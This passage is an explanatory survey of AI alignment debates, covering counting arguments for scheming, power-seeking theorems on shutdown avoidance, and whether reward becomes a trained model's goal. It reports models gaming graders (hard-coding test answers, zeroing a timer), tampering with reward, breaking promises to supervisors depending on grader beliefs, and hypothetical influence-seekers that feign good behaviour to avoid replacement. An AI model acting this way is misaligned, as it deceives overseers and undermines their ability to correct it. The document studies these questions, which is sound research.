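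A commenter called williawa replied that this only moves the problem up a level, because almost all ways of dividing up the possibilities give friendly minds only a small share. The author answered that this was "a counting argument about counting arguments" and had the same weakness. The author gave the example of all the possible strings of DNA that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse. Most of those animals would be blobs of brain, and hardly any would have legs. Yet the intelligent animals that evolution has produced very often have legs, because legs are useful. We don't know whether it is similarly easy to set up a process that selects for AI systems that do not kill us.

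Williawa used counting more modestly, as a starting point, with almost all later changes to it coming from the details of training. The author agreed that counting should provide some evidence and said this was perhaps a disagreement with Belrose and Pope. By then Williawa and the author were both close to Carlsmith's hazy version, though they still disagreed about how pessimistic the starting point should be.

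### What each side gave up, and the figure of 0.1%

Nobody in these exchanges defended an argument based on counting functions. Hubinger rejected it and said he had never relied on it, but he still held that counting programs or parameter settings could favor schemers. Carlsmith had never endorsed the strict version of the counting argument, and he kept the hazy version. Barnett agreed with the essay that the strict version was very weak, and he thought the hazy version was weak evidence.

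Belrose and Pope withdrew nothing of substance. Belrose told Turner that the principle of indifference was a mistake in general, not only when applied to functions. Belrose accepted that it was legitimate to use the distribution from which a network's initial parameters are drawn, but would not call the result a counting argument. The two sides therefore disagree less than the tone of the exchange suggests, since both would accept a calculation based on real networks, though neither has one.

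Belrose and Pope ended their essay by putting the chance of the "spontaneous emergence" of scheming at 0.1% or lower. That estimate does not follow from the failure of the counting argument. Someone who expected schemers only because of that argument should return to the probability they would have given without it, and the essay offers no way to work out what that is. If indifference is invalid, ignorance about training justifies neither a probability of one half nor one in a thousand.

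To justify a figure that low, Belrose and Pope needed positive evidence that training avoids producing schemers. They offered some "very briefly" and promised a fuller treatment later. They argued that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it can escape. They also argued that deep networks act like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming seems to require. These are sensible reasons to lower one's estimate, but they are general tendencies, and useful AI systems already do many things that require long reasoning and sharp responses to small cues.

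The essay also left out other routes to scheming. Carlsmith noted that his report contained two arguments about the path training takes, which don't just restate the counting argument. Barnett thought it more plausible that developers would accidentally reward deception, and Belrose replied that there was no need to address this without a concrete proposal. The word "spontaneous" may exclude such cases, and if so, the 0.1% covers only part of what people fear. Barnett complained that the term was vague, and thought it too early for anyone to be so confident about future systems.

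Researchers have since reported many cases of AI models deceiving people, which makes deception harder to dismiss as far-fetched. But these cases test the counting argument only if they show that a model was pursuing a long-term goal of its own, and that training produced such a goal because so many goals of that kind would have led to equally good performance in training.

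## What do the power-seeking theorems prove, and why did their author turn against a common use of them?

Alex Turner had spent years on proofs that count goals before he pressed Hubinger for a valid counting argument. The proofs concern the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that subgoals such as staying in operation serve many different final goals. Steve Omohundro argued for it in 2008 and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012. Skeptics answered that people were projecting human ambition onto machines. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) tried to clarify the dispute in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, with theorems about the best possible behavior for most goals. Rohin Shah, who had objected to deriving danger from coherence theorems alone, was one of the five authors.

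### How the theorems measure power

The theorems are about Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. The agent is always in one of a finite number of states and knows which one. Each action takes it to another state, sometimes at random. A reward function assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives that number as its reward for each step it spends there. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. A policy tells the agent what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total discounted reward on average.

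In the paper's main example, the agent can enter a left-hand room, enter a right-hand room, or shut down forever. It can never return to the start. The right-hand room has two states, and the agent can stay in either or switch between them. The left-hand room also has two states the agent can switch between, but it can stay in only one of them.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V*(s, γ) be the most discounted reward that an agent in state s can collect under a reward function R. They average this over many reward functions, after subtracting the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. They then rescale the result so that it does not grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

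POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E stands for the average over reward functions.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent that has shut down collects the same reward X at every step. Its discounted future reward is γX + γ²X + …, which equals γX/(1 − γ). The definition of POWER multiplies this by (1 − γ)/γ, which leaves X, and then takes the average. X averages 1/2, so the shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2.

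An agent in the right-hand room can go to whichever of the two states has the higher reward and stay there. The room's POWER is therefore the average of the larger of two draws. The larger draw is below x only if both are, which has probability x², so its average is ∫ x · 2x dx from 0 to 1, or 2/3. With k lasting states to choose from, the average is k/(k + 1).

The left-hand room falls in between. From the state where it can stay, the agent can collect the larger of the two rewards only on every other step. On the other steps it collects its own state's reward, which averages 1/2. As γ approaches 1, the two kinds of step count equally, so POWER approaches the midpoint of 2/3 and 1/2, which is 7/12.

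### Why "most" reward functions favor survival

These figures depend on the distribution from which we draw the rewards. If only the shutdown state ever carried any reward, it would have the most POWER. To avoid relying on one distribution, the paper takes any reward function and considers every way of reshuffling its numbers among the states. A claim holds for "most" reward functions, in the paper's sense, if at least as many reward functions favor it as oppose it within every such set of reshuffles.

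A small example leaves out the left-hand room and assigns rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to the shutdown state and the two states in the right-hand room. There are six ways to do this. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward will go to the state with reward 3. That is the shutdown state in two of the six cases and a right-hand state in the other four, so the agent avoids shutdown in most cases.

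The general proof relies on a symmetry. Swapping the rewards of the shutdown state and one right-hand state turns any reward function that favors shutdown into one that favors survival. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so those that favor shutdown cannot be in the majority. The other right-hand state is an extra option, so reward functions that favor survival can outnumber those that favor shutdown. The proof requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one.

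One version of the result holds at every discount rate, but the authors say its conditions are hard to satisfy. Another covers agents that maximize average reward over unlimited time and applies to many more environments. In Pac-Man, for instance, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions therefore favor staying alive, even though most look nothing like the game's real scoring.

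Turner and colleagues then extrapolated, suggesting that a misbehaving agent of this kind would generally stop its designers from deactivating it if it physically could. They also conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

### Limits in the paper itself

The paper covers only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments, and it cautions that real tasks are often only partly observable and that trained systems are rarely optimal. It does not claim to prove that superintelligent AI would seek power, and it leaves open when seeking POWER would disempower anyone else. It also notes that some reshuffles of a reward function may be more likely than others in practice, since designers usually try to specify a good one.

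An appendix shows that seeking more POWER can be a detour. At a junction, one road leads to three lasting states, and a shortcut reaches two of them sooner. With uniform random rewards, the road has a POWER of 3/4 and the shortcut 2/3. But an agent that already knows what it wants gains nothing from options it will never use, so the shortcut is optimal whenever the best of the three states is one of the two it reaches. This happens with probability 2/3.

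### Ofer's objections

A reader called Ofer questioned the theorems at length in forum comments on successive versions of the paper in 2020 and 2021. Ofer counted about 19 non-trivial definitions that readers had to master, and asked for a reasonably simple description of the environments the theorems covered and a reason to care about them. Ofer also thought the title could lead readers to think the paper proved a core argument for existential risk from AI.

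One of Ofer's counterexamples was a car on a one-way street. At each point the car can stay put or move on, but it can never go back, and the last point is equivalent to being shut down. If the street has five points, the car can reach all five from the first, so staying there keeps the most POWER. But the first point is the best place to stop under only one reward function in five, so moving on is usually optimal.

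Turner replied that the theorem still correctly predicts where the car will end up, since under four out of five reward functions it will not stop at the last point. The theorem does not predict the car's first move, because the car can wait and still reach every point it could reach by moving on. Turner agreed that the paper needed to explain this condition. The paper now describes the simpler case of a fork in the road, where two actions lead to separate sets of outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other.

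The theorem is harder to apply when the environment is random. If even one ghost in Pac-Man moves at random, no policy can guarantee any particular ending, so the outcomes available to a living player no longer include an exact copy of "game over". Ofer concluded that the theorem does not apply to that version of the game. The paper acknowledges that irregular randomness can make the symmetry it requires hard to satisfy.

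Ofer also objected to an example in which a robot crosses a room with a vase in it. According to the text Ofer quoted, optimal policies tend to avoid breaking the vase. Ofer pointed out that every reward function that favors an intact vase has a counterpart that favors a broken one, so the two kinds are equally common. Turner answered that the claim was about the robot's immediate choice, since a robot that leaves the vase alone can still break it later. In the current text, policies tend to avoid "immediately breaking the vase".

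A harder problem is deciding what counts as a state. If the environment keeps a complete log of the agent's actions, different histories always lead to different states, so the possible futures form a tree that branches equally everywhere. If every state in this tree gets an independent random reward, all the states have the same POWER, and shutdown is no worse than anything else. Turner accepted this but argued that the goals people give machines usually concern the world, not the log. He compared the log to Shah's utility functions over whole histories, which can make any behavior optimal.

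Ofer thought it made no sense that a small log could eliminate instrumental convergence. Turner's reply is plausible, but it depends on a judgement about which goals are realistic, so counting goals cannot establish the thesis alone. Bertrand's paradox involves the same difficulty, because the probability depends on which possibilities we treat as equally likely.

### What changed in later versions, and how people used the paper

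An early version covered only a class of "neutral" reward distributions and stated that certain actions were "always" useful and power-seeking. Turner admitted this sentence was poorly worded. Later versions used reshuffling to cover any distribution and emphasized more strongly the symmetries an environment must have. The appendix on detours includes an example that Turner described as similar to one of Ofer's.

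The paper's title stayed the same. Ofer advised people not to cite the paper as formal proof of a core alignment argument, and noted that a prominent critic of AI safety had read an early version as formalizing instrumental convergence. Turner agreed with the advice but thought the new version no longer needed the warning, because he had hedged it more carefully than most work he could recall. Another commenter had often pointed DeepMind researchers to the paper, because a formal conference paper persuaded them more than Omohundro's essay did.

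Richard Ngo doubted the whole approach and warned that theorizing about optimal agents could be "actively harmful" to understanding real ones. Turner compared his method to working out how a spherical cow would roll downhill. He thought it better to start with a simple case and then add the important ways real cows differ than to refuse to consider it.

### Retargetability, and Turner's change of mind

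In 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli, who had also worked on the first paper, published a sequel that no longer assumed optimal behavior, full observability or a finite number of options. Its crucial assumption was that a decision procedure is retargetable, meaning that changing some setting, such as the reward function, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

The earlier example with rewards of 3, 2 and 1 shows why the result doesn't require an optimal agent. An agent that seeks the lowest reward chooses shutdown only in the two of six cases where shutdown has a reward of 1, so it also avoids shutdown in the other four. The sequel covers such agents, agents that settle for a good enough option, and agents that sample a few plans at random and pick the best. It also covers systems trained by reinforcement learning, under certain modeling assumptions.

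When Turner posted the sequel, he wrote that his first paper had "super strongly" made the mistake of treating reward as a trained system's goal. Reward adjusts the system's parameters during training, but the system need not adopt it as a goal. He also now considered optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, which conceded much of what Ngo had said. He thought the sequel made the mistake about reward less badly and had some chance of applying to realistic training. Even so, he had put off sharing it because he thought common worries about "utility maximization" were subtly misguided and that the result would make them worse.

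His 2024 memo on counting arguments was harsher. He wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours into proving power-seeking theorems because of the popular idea that reinforcement learning produces reward maximizers. In a footnote he called himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments", since he had written two papers of them. But he withdrew none of the theorems. He was still proud of the first paper, thought it well written within its scope, and had added disclaimers about reward to an updated version.

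### When a valid theorem does not apply

None of these objections identified an error in a proof. The problem is the inference from "most reward functions favor survival" to "a trained AI system will probably resist shutdown". Four of the six reshuffles in the example favor survival, but survival-seeking will be rare if developers almost always end up with a system that values shutdown most, and common if their methods usually mistakenly produce one that favors survival. The theorem is true in both cases because it counts reward functions and doesn't estimate how often training produces a system that pursues each one.

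To reach a conclusion about a trained system, someone would have to show that the system has goals, that its goals resemble a draw from the reshuffled set, and that its surroundings have the right symmetry. They would also have to show that keeping options open means taking control away from people. Retargetability removes the need to assume that the system behaves optimally, but the other premises are still required.

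The theorems do rebut skeptics who thought that only a machine with human instincts could have a reason to avoid shutdown. The agents in these models have no instincts, yet for most reward functions they get more reward by avoiding shutdown. This shows that the worry is coherent, but not that it is likely to come true.

### Thorstad's five challenges

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) began by arguing that catastrophe requires many AI agents to want power so much that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity. Showing that power would help agents achieve their goals is not enough. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

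Thorstad's first challenge, premise shifting, is that the theorems support a different claim. They are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. In Turner's sense, an agent has more power when it is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent that thinks shutdown is best can even seek power in this sense by shutting itself down.

The second challenge, the wise fool problem, is that the agents are supposed to be clever enough to defeat humanity, but the models represent them with simple reinforcement learning, which most researchers consider inadequate even for modeling human thought. This is a reason to doubt the models, though a simplification is harmful only if adding the missing detail would change the conclusion.

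The third challenge, designer neutrality, is the most damaging to the count, because reshuffling rewards shows what might happen if nobody used judgement in designing the system. Thorstad finds the same fault in a 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, in which an agent divides resources among the regions of a simple universe. The agent takes resources from any region it doesn't care about if it can use them elsewhere. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and compares it to grinding coffee beans every morning, which he does because he cares little about the beans. The designers choose how much weight the agent gives each region, so they could make it care a great deal about the one where people live.

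The fourth challenge is that the threat may be easy to fix. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, like counting sheep. If Dreamland has ten states, the right-hand room has two, and each state has a different reward, the highest reward is in Dreamland in ten cases out of twelve. By the theorems' reasoning, most agents would now go there.

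A defender could accept this, but then designers could remove the threat by adding Dreamland. Or the defender could say that a sensible agent would regard all those sheep as much the same and treat Dreamland like shutdown. But then the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do, which also undermines the original argument about shutdown. Like Ofer's log, Dreamland changes the number of states without changing anything an agent with ordinary goals would care about.

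The last challenge, amorality, is that the modeled agents lack moral understanding or motivation. For example, a person who meets an old lady could help, insult, mug or murder her. Most ways of reassigning values among these acts would rank something above helping, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reduced the list to three challenges: premise shifting, the easy fix and "motivational inertness". The last is the objection that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reshuffled versions of them. He grants that reshuffling would matter if a slightly different training process could easily have produced the reshuffled values, but he doubts that this is true of a system that can learn morality from reasonably good data.

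To support this, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living human tumors to speed up cancer research, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about its motives, because a model hiding bad motives would give the same answer. Thorstad's objection shows that the theorems cannot predict what training will produce, but his optimism about moral learning is also a claim about training and needs separate evidence.

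### Replies and later work

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) accepted that nobody had given a satisfactory general proof that power is a convergent instrumental goal. He tried to save what was right in the idea by dropping the reinforcement learning framework. His agents move through a finite tree of choices and chance events, and may have any utility function over the final outcomes. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing that function at random, from any distribution in which swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves the probabilities unchanged.

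Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of lotteries over outcomes that it can bring about. If one option offers every lottery that another does, and more, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose it. If the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the option with the larger set. But real choices are rarely like this, because most close off some possibilities while opening others.

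He therefore tried a looser measure that ignores the outcomes' labels, much as Turner's symmetries do. Going up gives a 1/2 chance of outcome A, a 1/3 chance of B and a 1/6 chance of C. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries. The chances of A, B and C are 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 in the first, and 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6 in the second. Swapping A and B turns the upper lottery into the first lower one, so by this measure going down gives more power. But an agent that prefers A to B will go up and one that prefers B to A will go down, so a random agent is equally likely to do either.

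Tarsney concluded that we often cannot rank an agent's options by power unless we know something about its goals. He expects the thesis to be more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. His analysis partly vindicates the thesis, but it still relies on goals drawn at random, and he was unsure how much weight to give the wider argument for catastrophe.

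Other philosophers have attacked the claim that a rational agent will try to keep its present goals. According to *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, an agent that abandons a goal does not, by doing so, fail to take the means to any goal it has. A machine that switches its goal from making paperclips to making staples no longer has a paperclip goal to neglect. As with Thornley's rule for incomplete preferences, what rationality requires may differ from what a machine will do. A program that still chooses plans by how many paperclips they lead to will rank the switch to staples low, whether or not rationality requires it to.

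*The Veto Variable* (2026) still starts from instrumental convergence, but it tries to avoid Dmitri Gallow's criticism that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent toward certain choices and don't guarantee them. The paper derives an incentive from assumptions about an agent's persistence, without assuming any distribution over goals. It concedes that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size is not enough to predict what the agent will do.

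## What happened when a correction was itself challenged?

Alex Turner blamed a popular assumption, that reinforcement learning produces agents that want reward, for much of the effort he wasted on the power-seeking theorems. He had already tried to correct this assumption in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). One standard textbook defines reinforcement learning as learning what to do "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and Turner admitted that he had believed the assumption through a PhD on the subject. Critics soon pointed to algorithms that his correction did not fit, and in 2025 many readers thought that cheating by language models had refuted it.

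### What reward does to a network

Turner's argument starts from how training uses the reward. In the simplest policy-gradient method, a network in situation s tries an action a and gets a reward R. The training program then changes the network's parameters θ by a variant of the gradient descent rule,

θ ← θ + η R ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the network gave to that action. The gradient is the direction that makes the action more probable, and R determines how far the parameters move.

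Suppose a robot can pick up a piece of trash or ignore it, and a single parameter x sets the probability of picking it up at 1/(1 + e^−x). At x = 0 the probability is 50%, and the gradient of its logarithm is 0.5. If the robot picks up the trash and the step size η is 1, a reward of 1 raises x to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A reward of 2 raises the probability to 73%, a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged, and a reward of −1 lowers it to 38%. The robot does not need access to any of these numbers, because the reward R appears only in the program that adjusts the robot. Popular methods such as PPO replace R with an estimate of how much better the action turned out than expected, but the estimate scales the adjustment in the same way.

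Suppose a person gives the reward by pressing a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Training strengthens whatever led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Turner saw no reason for this robot to seize the button. It had never acted in order to get the button pressed, so training had never strengthened a tendency to seek that. A robot that cared about putting trash away would have a reason not to press the button, since pressing it would train the robot to care about something else.

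Turner called an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can have only one. A person like this would rather have the reward that normally comes from eating pizza than the pizza. Turner predicted that reward would not become the main motive of agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, though it might be a minor one.

One objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward, so it should select agents that want it. Turner replied that by the same reasoning, evolution should have produced people who care mainly about spreading their genes, which it didn't. Also, as with the red doors in the maze, training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes along with reward. This reply shows that we can't infer an agent's motive from the selection alone, but not that wanting reward is unlikely, since that motive is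 also consistent with the selection.

Turner needed a further argument to show that training was unlikely to produce a robot that seeks reward. To anyone who asked why an untrained robot would not think "putting trash away will lead to reward" and have that thought strengthened, he replied by asking why it would not think "putting trash away will make the wall blue", if the room happened to be blue. He saw no reason to single out either thought. But he acknowledged that he had not analyzed what happens when training starts from a language model, and that training on a wide variety of tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, which all the tasks have in common. AI companies now start from language models and train them on a wide variety of tasks.

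### Bostrom's passage

In the March 2024 memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, where he also attacked counting arguments, Turner used the same reasoning against Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom had written that reinforcement-learning methods typically involve "creating a system that seeks to maximize a reward signal". He concluded that such a system would tend to wirehead (take control of its own reward signal) as it became more intelligent, and that reinforcement learning therefore looked unpromising.

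Turner called this "nonsense". He wrote that nobody had ever used reinforcement learning to train an artificial system that intentionally seeks to maximize reward. He added that Bostrom's conclusion would have led people to neglect reinforcement learning from human feedback, which had become one of the best available tools for aligning AI.

Several commenters thought Turner's correction was unfair to Bostrom. One pointed out that the book describes algorithms that gradually learn to estimate the value of each state or action, not the policy-gradient methods Turner had in mind. Another read Bostrom as discussing a system that keeps learning while it acts and plans for long-term consequences. These replies make Bostrom's worry reasonable for some designs, but they don't justify the word "typically", because the passage moves from what the algorithm's designers want to what the system wants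 without an argument. Turner's claim that there had never been a single case was also too strong.

### A network that responds to reward

Turner's account of the robot best fits model-free methods, which strengthen or weaken tendencies without predicting what an action will lead to. A model-based system predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the action with the best result. If it scores results by reward, it is seeking reward in the ordinary sense.

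On September 18, 2023, Turner added a note to the essay saying that it "addresses the model-free policy gradient setting". He named no critic there, but he used nearly the same words in a comment defending the essay, where he regretted that it had apparently been unclear. The restriction had some basis in the original text, where he said that he had started with model-free methods and that the choice of algorithm might matter. But he also wrote that he thought the main lessons applied generally, and he later repeated that only the analysis was limited to the model-free case.

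Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that the essay's claim fails even within the narrower scope, because a model-free method can train a network that itself plans for reward. In Gwern's example, a network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. If the network has no memory, training makes it choose left. If somebody swaps the levers after training, it keeps choosing left forever.

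Gwern then trains a network with memory by the same method, but gives it a record of its past rewards and occasionally swaps the levers. After a swap, the trained network picks the wrong lever a few times, perhaps five, and then changes to the other one without any change to its parameters. It has learned to treat a run of failures as evidence of a swap and to choose the lever that now gives the reward.

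The lever example is a good counterexample to the inference that a network cannot pursue reward because nothing in the update rule tells it to. Both this inference and the one Turner attacked fail because neither a training method's purpose nor its mechanism determines what the trained network does. But the example does not contain a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. Choosing the rewarded lever is both the task and the way to get reward, so we can't tell which the network would give up if they conflicted.

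Turner conceded that a system that searches directly for the highest reward does optimize reward. He denied that this describes AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing itself, because its search relies mainly on learned estimates of how good a position is. Gwern replied that a long enough search would correct any errors in those estimates. They disagreed partly about AlphaZero and partly about how much of a system's skill must come from such a search before the system counts as optimizing reward.

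### Models that cheat on tests

By 2025, developers often saw language models exploit flaws in how their work was graded. For example, a model asked to write a program might hard-code the answers the tests expected. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this often enough that people asked Turner whether reward was the optimization target after all.

Olli Järviniemi had reviewed the 2022 essay and ranked it among the best posts of its year, then retracted the review. When Turner asked why, Järviniemi said it was partly out of insecurity about not knowing the algorithms in detail and partly out of conformity with people who disagreed with Turner. Järviniemi then restored the review, clarifying that various forms of reward-seeking were very likely and that Claude's cheating was a real case. Järviniemi considered this compatible with the essay's basic point that reward does not become a model's goal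 by definition.

Turner nearly conceded more. He drafted a post saying "I guess part of Reward≠OT's empirical predictions were wrong", using his abbreviation for the essay, but didn't publish it because he remembered that the essay had not been about this kind of cheating. In December 2025 he published a defense instead.

Turner argued that people use "reward hacking" for two different things, and traced this to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. In reward optimization, a system tries to increase the reward number for its own sake, for example by overwriting the program that computes it. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well, such as storing the answers to the tests. He said that almost all the cases people had seen were specification gaming. He then listed three claims from the essay and their status.

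| Claim | Turner's verdict in December 2025 | Main support he gave |
|---|---|---|
| Reward is not a trained system's goal by definition | Stands | What a system wants is a question about the results of training |
| In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals | Stands | Reward adjusts the network |
| Reinforcement learning will not produce systems that primarily optimize the reward signal | Supported so far, but less certain than in 2022 | In an Anthropic experiment that nudged Claude toward editing its own reward function, it did so in 8 of 33,000 trials |

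The experiment is good evidence that the model rarely tampered with its reward. It is much weaker evidence about models that choose actions to get reward without tampering, and Turner acknowledged that nobody had experimental data on such models.

Turner also withdrew his 2022 argument that an agent would develop other values before it learned what reward was, as children come to love their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. Language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so some of their early thoughts may be about reward, and reinforcement learning can strengthen those thoughts. For the same reason, the reply about the blue wall no longer works. Turner now considered reward optimization more likely than he had in 2022, though he still predicted that ordinary training would not produce it spontaneously.

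The 2022 essay repeatedly discusses buttons and wireheading but not storing test answers, so the distinction between the two kinds of reward hacking was not invented to escape the objection. The essay's definition of a reward optimizer is less helpful to Turner. A model that passes the tests without writing the program has arguably chosen reward without task completion, and the definition explicitly includes agents with no internal representation of reward. To exclude this model, Turner has to count passing the tests as its task. His 2025 conditions for proving him wrong are stricter, requiring a system that chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time in varied settings and also tries to influence the reward signal itself.

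Some people who replied to Turner accepted the distinction but doubted it mattered much. One commenter thought models such as OpenAI's o3 want to "solve the task", where the task is closer to what the grader checks than to what people intended. They did not expect o3 to overwrite its reward if it could, but thought a stronger version of the same tendency would be dangerous for similar reasons. Another commenter asked why developers should care, since a model in use normally has no reward signal to overwrite. Someone answered that a developer who expected a true reward optimizer would put more effort into securing the reward.

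A further reply described an AI that was supposed to make a program run faster and instead changed the timer to report zero. This could be reward tampering if the timer is part of the reward function, or specification gaming if the timer only supplies information to it. Another commenter preferred to call it specification gaming, comparing the timer to a camera, but agreed that some cases would be borderline.

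### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

When a grader rewards what developers want, a model that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) distinguished these two kinds of model in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about the grader. They defined reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Citing Turner's essay, they did not count a model as reward-seeking merely because it earns high reward.

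A model may treat a description of the grader's tastes in a prompt as a trick. The team therefore trained models further on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents that presented those tastes as fact. Describing only one party's tastes was ambiguous, because a model might infer that users want whatever the grader likes. So each set of documents described the grader and another party as having opposite preferences about a minor point of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. The team trained a second copy of the model on the same documents with the preferences swapped.

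If G is the grader, D the other party and f a feature such as single quotes, the measure is

gap = rate of f when G wants f and D does not − rate of f when D wants f and G does not.

Suppose one copy uses single quotes in 90% of its programs when the grader favors them, and the other uses single quotes in 30% of its programs when the grader favors double quotes. The gap is 60 percentage points. A model that always used single quotes out of habit would have a gap of zero.

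To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The team attributed this to imperfect training, since the original model already favored the grader. They also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat. The average gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the cheating version, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

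The main test used four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that did not include safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in the grader's favor grew as training continued, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. Gaps between parties other than the grader changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become better at learning from documents.

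The team then replaced programming style with honesty. In one test, a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but cannot finish the job without it.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke it when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate, so learning that the grader wanted the job finished changed little. Learning that the grader wanted honesty nearly stopped the lying. The model's honesty therefore depended heavily on its beliefs about the grader. A second test, in which a model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

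The findings apply to unreleased checkpoints and mostly to programming. The team also could not rule out that something in the documents favored one side. The definition covers both models that value approval for its own sake and schemers that want it as a means to something else. The promise test also doesn't offer the choice in Turner's definition, because finishing the task and earning the reward go together, and the model gives up honesty to get both.

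*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account of the study, describes a closer case. A user asked a checkpoint from late in training for a random odd number, while stray data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4, choosing reward over the task. However, the team had picked this transcript as an illustration, and one answer cannot show that a model does this reliably.

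### Other things a successful model might want

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (January 2026) questions the focus on reward for a different reason. Wanting reward is a plausible result of training because it is a simple goal that leads to good performance on every task. Several other goals share these properties, and the essay groups them with reward-seeking under the name "fitness-seeking".

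One member wants a high reward for its whole attempt at a task, called an episode. Another cares only about what will strengthen its present action. In basic policy-gradient training, that is the return, the sum of the present and later rewards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …,

where γ discounts later rewards. If three actions earn rewards of 5, 0 and 1 and there is no discounting, the return on the last action is only 1. At that point an agent of this kind has no interest in protecting the 5 it has already earned. Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end, and in that case the two kinds of agent behave alike. A third member of the family, the influence-seeker, wants developers to keep it and put it to use, even if this means giving up reward.

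These differences affect whether developers can detect the problem. Redwood Research describes an "honest test" where developers give an AI real control over its own training inside an isolated computer system. An AI that cares only about its current reward should set the reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developers will then replace it. An influence-seeker would behave well to avoid replacement. Developers who keep training away the motives they notice might therefore end up with an influence-seeker or a schemer.

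Turner had made reward-seeking seem less special by pointing out that other things are also correlated with reward in training. This argument extends his own point to being kept and deployed, which is correlated with reward too. The argument is still conceptual, since no experiment has distinguished these motives in a real model. Measuring the gap in the grader's favor would not distinguish them, because an influence-seeker would also follow the grader if it thought its survival depended on the grader's approval.

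### Which claims stand

The claim about definitions still holds. Knowing that a developer used reinforcement learning does not tell us what goals the resulting system has. The claim that reward functions do not represent goals also holds as a description of the update rule, but it is easy to read too much into it. Developers often choose a reward to express what they want, and a network can learn to pursue whatever its grader approves of.

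Turner's prediction about trained systems has become much narrower. He first applied it to deep reinforcement learning in general, then limited the analysis to model-free methods, and in 2025 emphasized attempts to influence the reward signal itself. Nobody has shown that the narrow version is false. But the 2022 essay also said there was no strong reason to focus on reward optimizers, and this advice looks poor now that researchers have found a model whose honesty depends on what it thinks its grader rewards.

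Both sides could cite the same examples of models cheating because "reward" can mean either a number in a training program or the approval of whoever is grading. Turner had shown that a network need not pursue the number. Many readers thought he had shown that it would not seek approval, so they believed the cheating refuted him. In slides on reward in human minds, de Font Reaulx similarly distinguishes reward as a signal for learning from reward as what an agent tries to achieve, and calls the search for something that can fill both roles "the puzzle of reward".

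Turner had a related dispute with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio after a talk in which, by Turner's account, Bengio presented reinforcement learning as producing reward maximizers. A commenter suggested that Bengio might have meant only that training searches for a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Turner was fairly sure that Bengio had been talking about what trained systems would try to do, though he said Bengio later seemed to back away from that claim.

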